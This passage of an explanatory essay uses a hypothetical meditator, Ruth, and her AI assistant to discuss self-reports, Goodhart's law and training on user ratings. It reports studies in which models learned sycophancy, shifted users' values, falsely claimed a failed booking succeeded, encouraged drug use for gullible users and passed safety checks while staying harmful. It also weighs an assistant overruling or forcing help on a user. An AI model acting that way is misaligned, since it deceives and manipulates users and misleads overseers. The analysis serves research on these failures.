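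| Past feeling | The worst and last moments dominate, and she neglects how long it went on | Ratings she gave at the time | Medium |
| Reasons | She names a plausible or flattering cause and overlooks one she wasn't attending to | Dated records of meals, sleep and sittings | Medium for factors she was weighing up; low for the rest |
| Reality or the self | She takes a feeling of certainty for knowledge | Arguments and evidence that don't rely on the experience | Close to zero for the claim, though she may describe the experience accurately |
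| The general good | She hears mostly from people who stayed and who share her expectations | A randomised trial that keeps surveying people who quit | Low |

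## Acting on reports: manipulation and overruling

These weights would suit an assistant that only listens, but Ruth's assistant also talks to her every evening and runs her reminders, so it can change both what she reports and how she lives. If its developers reward it when people report feeling well, it may learn to elicit those reports without improving anyone's welfare. Teaching it to distrust reports may lead it to overrule people about their own feelings.

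### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. People usually put Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

American hospitals may have had this problem with reports of pain. From 2012, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, tied part of hospitals' payments to a patient survey that included questions about how well staff had controlled pain. Doctors complained that this pushed them to prescribe opioids, which can improve a patient's answers while leaving the patient worse off. Medicare dropped the pain questions from its payment formula from 2018, though it said it knew of no study showing that they had affected opioid prescribing.

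The formula R = θ + b + e shows what goes wrong. Suppose the assistant can end the evening's conversation in two ways, with these invented effects on Ruth:

| What the assistant does | Change in her welfare (θ) | Change in bias (b) | Change in her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades her to go to bed at ten | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Tells her she has reached a rare stage of practice | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 |

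Training on her ratings will favour the flattery. Her average rating will then rise by 1.7, and developers who apply their earlier weight of 0.49 will credit the assistant with an improvement of about 0.8, four times the real one. They calculated that weight for a bias that didn't depend on the assistant's behaviour. This can happen without the assistant intending to deceive anyone, because training makes highly rated replies more common whatever the reason for the rating.

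The assistant could also raise Ruth's rating without flattery, by asking for it straight after her sitting, when she feels best. Or it could teach her that exhaustion is a sign of purification, so that she rates the same evening a nine. That last case is the hardest to judge, because the teaching might improve how she feels as well as her rating, and people who have adapted to having very little can be sincerely content.

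### What users reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people too much. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several it already used in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

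OpenAI's tests didn't stop the sycophantic model from being released. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy. It relied on the users' reactions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped to train the model and was then used to check the training, so the check was biased in the same way as the training. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and suspected a combination of causes, so nobody can tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

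Experiments show more clearly what people reward. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models' answers supported the poster in 51% of cases.

The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified in one randomly chosen group and as unjustified in the other. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again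 13% higher.

In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which 801 people read advice that supposedly came from either a human or an AI system. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery swayed their judgement just as much. Warning Ruth that she is talking to a machine would therefore probably not protect her.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and some people may have been right to feel vindicated. The experiments with invented dilemmas avoided this second problem by using cases the forum had already judged, and they found larger effects. But all the participants lived in the United States, and the experiments measured what people intended to do, not how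 their relationships fared.

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. They used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, or that the person was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. In one group of severe cases, which closely resembles Ruth's, users claimed to be prophets or spiritually awakened, and the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

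Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values gave much lower ones. The second group's low ratings are partly a matter of definition, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify that group. But the pattern also fits the explanation that people mark a chatbot down only for harm they notice, and those it has persuaded of something false don't know they have been misled.

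The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, selecting the replies the model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. Careful training had apparently removed the preference for such replies seen in raw ratings, without making the reward model penalise them.

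These ratings may record exactly what people preferred at the time, unlike the mistakes of the annotators who overlooked a swapped reply.

### Learners that can change what people value

An assistant that talks to Ruth for years could change what she wants as well as what she says. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of a learning agent so that a person's values can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does.

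In their example, Bob's system can show him conspiracy theories. He initially rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates seeing more at +100. The running total goes from −100 to 0 to +100, so influencing Bob produces a net gain by the third step. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in will turn him into a conspiracy theorist against his original wishes, and he will approve of it afterwards.

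The numbers alone don't show that this is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems desirable. For example, Ruth may have hated her first months of sitting and been glad of them ever since.

Designers therefore have to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Suppose Ruth set up the reminders herself last winter. The table applies five of the rules to her.

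| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ruth's at each moment | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| Ruth's at the end | It can change her in any way that she ends up endorsing |
| Ruth's at the start | She can never change her mind about the reminders |
| That of an ideal Ruth whom the designers specify | The designers have to decide which of her values are correct |
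| That of every Ruth she might become, all of whom must find the assistant at least as good as none | The assistant may have to do nothing |

Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. A short-sighted system won't attempt slow campaigns of persuasion, but it also ignores delayed harms. It will offer clickbait even though this makes people trust its recommendations less later.

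Williams, Carroll and colleagues later tested what happens when developers train a model on this kind of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they rewarded Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, for approval from simulated users. When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the user that it had succeeded. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement. It did so even when only 2% of the users were gullible enough to reward this, and it gave the other 98% sensible advice, so a check of the average conversation would have found little wrong. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how many real people would give such feedback.

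Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that developers should stop treating people's preferences as fixed targets and should govern how AI systems change them. They want changes in a person's values to be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. They propose a framework but report no experiments. Ruth's case suggests a difficulty with the last condition, because the tradition she endorses on reflection also taught her how to reflect.

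### First-person authority

If reports are this easy to corrupt, a developer might prefer an assistant that acts on its own estimate and overrules the person's report when the two disagree. The main objection is that people are presumed to be right about their own minds, which philosophers call first-person authority. This is partly a claim about evidence, and research on introspection supports it only for some kinds of report. It is also a claim about standing, because even if someone else can read Ruth's mood better than she can, it is her mood and her evening, and a mistake about them will mostly hurt her.

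Doctors have often overruled people about pain, and their errors have affected some groups more than others. In 2000 Knox Todd and colleagues reported on 217 people treated for broken limbs at an Atlanta emergency department. Staff gave painkillers to 74% of the white patients and 57% of the Black patients, although the medical notes recorded similar complaints of pain in both groups. Kelly Hoffman and colleagues (2016) found one possible reason in a study of 222 white medical students and trainee doctors. About half accepted at least one false claim about biological differences, such as that Black people have thicker skin. These participants rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended less suitable treatment.

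A false theory about who feels pain is enough to make an honest report look exaggerated, and an assistant that learned from past medical decisions how far to discount reports would learn the same prejudice. In response to this kind of dismissal, the American nurse Margo McCaffery taught from 1968 that pain is whatever the person experiencing it says it is.

Another danger is that nothing Ruth says could change the assistant's conclusion that she is exhausted. It accepts her report if she says she is exhausted, but if she says she is at peace, it concludes that her doctrine is hiding the exhaustion. Sigmund Freud discussed the same complaint about psychoanalysis in 1937. The complaint was that analysts took an interpretation as confirmed whether the patient accepted or rejected it, because they treated rejection as resistance.

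Probability theory rules out the worst version of this. Suppose that before asking, the assistant puts the chance that Ruth is in distress at 25%. It thinks there is a 10% chance that she will admit to distress, and if she does, it will raise its estimate to 70%. The estimate before the question has to equal the average of the possible estimates after it, so if she says she is at peace, the new estimate must be

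(0.25 − 0.1 × 0.7) / 0.9 = 0.20

An assistant that would become more worried whatever she answered has made an arithmetic mistake. It could consistently keep its estimate at 25% if it expected her to claim to be at peace whether or not she was. That may be fair for one stock phrase, but if the assistant treats everything she says this way, she can no longer correct it. As a simple precaution, the assistant can record, before it asks, which answers would change its estimate and by how much.

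Simple deference also fails some people, because it helps only those who complain. Sandra Ward and colleagues (1993) asked 270 people with cancer about worries that made them reluctant to report pain or take painkillers, including the belief that good patients don't complain. Patients who were taking too little medication for their pain had stronger worries than the others. A nurse who applied McCaffery's rule by waiting to hear about pain would have failed these patients. Similarly, an assistant that took every "I'm at peace" as final would fail anyone whose teachers, family or employer had trained them to say it.

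Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI system that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. But they put immediate safety first for people in acute crisis. Ruth's five hours of sleep and one meal a day fall somewhere between ordinary life and acute crisis.

### What to do at 80 per cent

Much of the conflict eases once the assistant separates what it believes from what it does. Suppose it has weighed all the evidence and thinks it 80% likely that Ruth is at peace, as she says, and 20% likely that she is in distress. It can do nothing, offer help by asking about her sleep and suggesting a doctor, or force help on her by contacting the doctor without her consent. Suppose an unneeded offer of help does 1 unit of harm, missing her distress does 10, and forcing help on her when she is at peace does 20. For simplicity, assume that help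 always works when she needs it.

| Action | Cost if she is at peace | Cost if she is in distress | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Offer help | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Force help | 20 | 0 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |

The assistant should offer help, perhaps by asking Ruth how she has been sleeping, even though it thinks she is probably right about how she feels. With these numbers, offering help is better than doing nothing when the chance of distress is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Forcing help is better than doing nothing only when the chance is above two in three.

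The loss figures are invented, but some of the conclusions hold even if the figures change a lot. If Ruth would turn down the offer half the time when in distress, the expected loss from offering help rises from 0.8 to 1.8, which is still slightly less than the loss from doing nothing. Forcing help would have a lower expected loss than offering it only if the chance of distress were above about 79%. Even that threshold assumes that forcing help on a distressed person does no harm, when it might well stop her from confiding in the assistant again.

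Repeating the offer changes the result more. If the 10 covers a whole month of missed distress, one offer is worth making, but unneeded offers over 30 nights have an expected loss of 0.8 × 30, or 24. The assistant does better to ask once, accept the answer, and agree with Ruth on a date to look at her sleep again.

Another problem with the table is that it treats peace and need as opposites. Ruth could be at peace and still be damaging her health, so the assistant can bring up her sleep even if it accepts that she is at peace. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argues that a passer-by may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he only risks falling, and understands that risk, the passer-by should let him decide. Ruth's assistant has time to warn her. It can show her the six weeks of data, explain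 plainly how she may be harming her health, and then turn off the reminders if she still wants that.

### Comparing safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to ask again in neutral words, such as "What was this evening like?" If Ruth's answer changes, the wording mattered. An unchanged answer is less informative, because her doctrine can shape her reply to any wording. Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. If an assistant keeps asking a person whether she is really at peace, the questions alone may make her begin to doubt it.

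The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the reply. Having someone else rate the reply might therefore reduce flattery. This would work well for factual advice, but only the person who wrote the prompt can rate how they feel.

Another option is to delay the rating until people have seen what happened. In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That August, it said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The best evidence for delay comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared two shopping chatbots. One was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulation of what the customer bought and whether it met their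 needs. Language models played the customers during training. Then 200 real people used the chatbots to shop for products with a required feature, such as an 8K screen.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the purchase met the person's needs (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
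| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings left them much worse off. Their immediate ratings of that chatbot had no detectable correlation with how well they had done, as Goodhart's law would predict. The correlation was clear for the other chatbot.

Delay worked here because a customer can find out whether a screen has 8K resolution. If Ruth waits a month to rate this evening, she will rely on memory and the same doctrine. An assistant rewarded only for her later verdict would also have an incentive to change her until she approved, which is the flaw Carroll and colleagues find in counting only a person's final judgement. Delayed ratings are therefore most useful when something independent happens in the meantime, such as a blood test or a week of full nights' sleep.

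Requiring consent before any attempt to change someone's beliefs would address manipulation more directly. Ruth could agree in advance that the assistant may challenge her ideas about sleep but not her religion, and she could withdraw that permission. Her consent should be specific, because "help me feel calmer" doesn't authorise the assistant to persuade her that exhaustion is calm. But a consent requirement covers only attempts the assistant can recognise, and a model that has learned from ratings to flatter people isn't following a plan it could disclose. Consent to a deep change is also never fully informed, since Ruth can't know beforehand what she will care about afterwards.

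Developers can also keep some measures out of training, so that no version of the assistant has learned to improve them. Ruth's answers to questions at random times could be one such measure, if the developers used them only to check whether her evening ratings still meant what they used to. OpenAI's expert testers provided such a check in April 2025, but the company overrode it because the numbers looked better.

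The measure developers hold back has to detect the harm in question. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training of their manipulative models, the models scored better on safety evaluations but remained nearly as harmful, so the scores would have falsely reassured developers. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data instead helped somewhat, but in some settings the manipulation became subtler.

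A measure can also become a target without entering the training data. If developers build twenty versions of the assistant and release the one with the best result on the hidden check, they have selected for that result, and some of that version's advantage will come from the check's biases. They can slow this by looking at the check rarely and using it to reject bad versions rather than to choose the best one.
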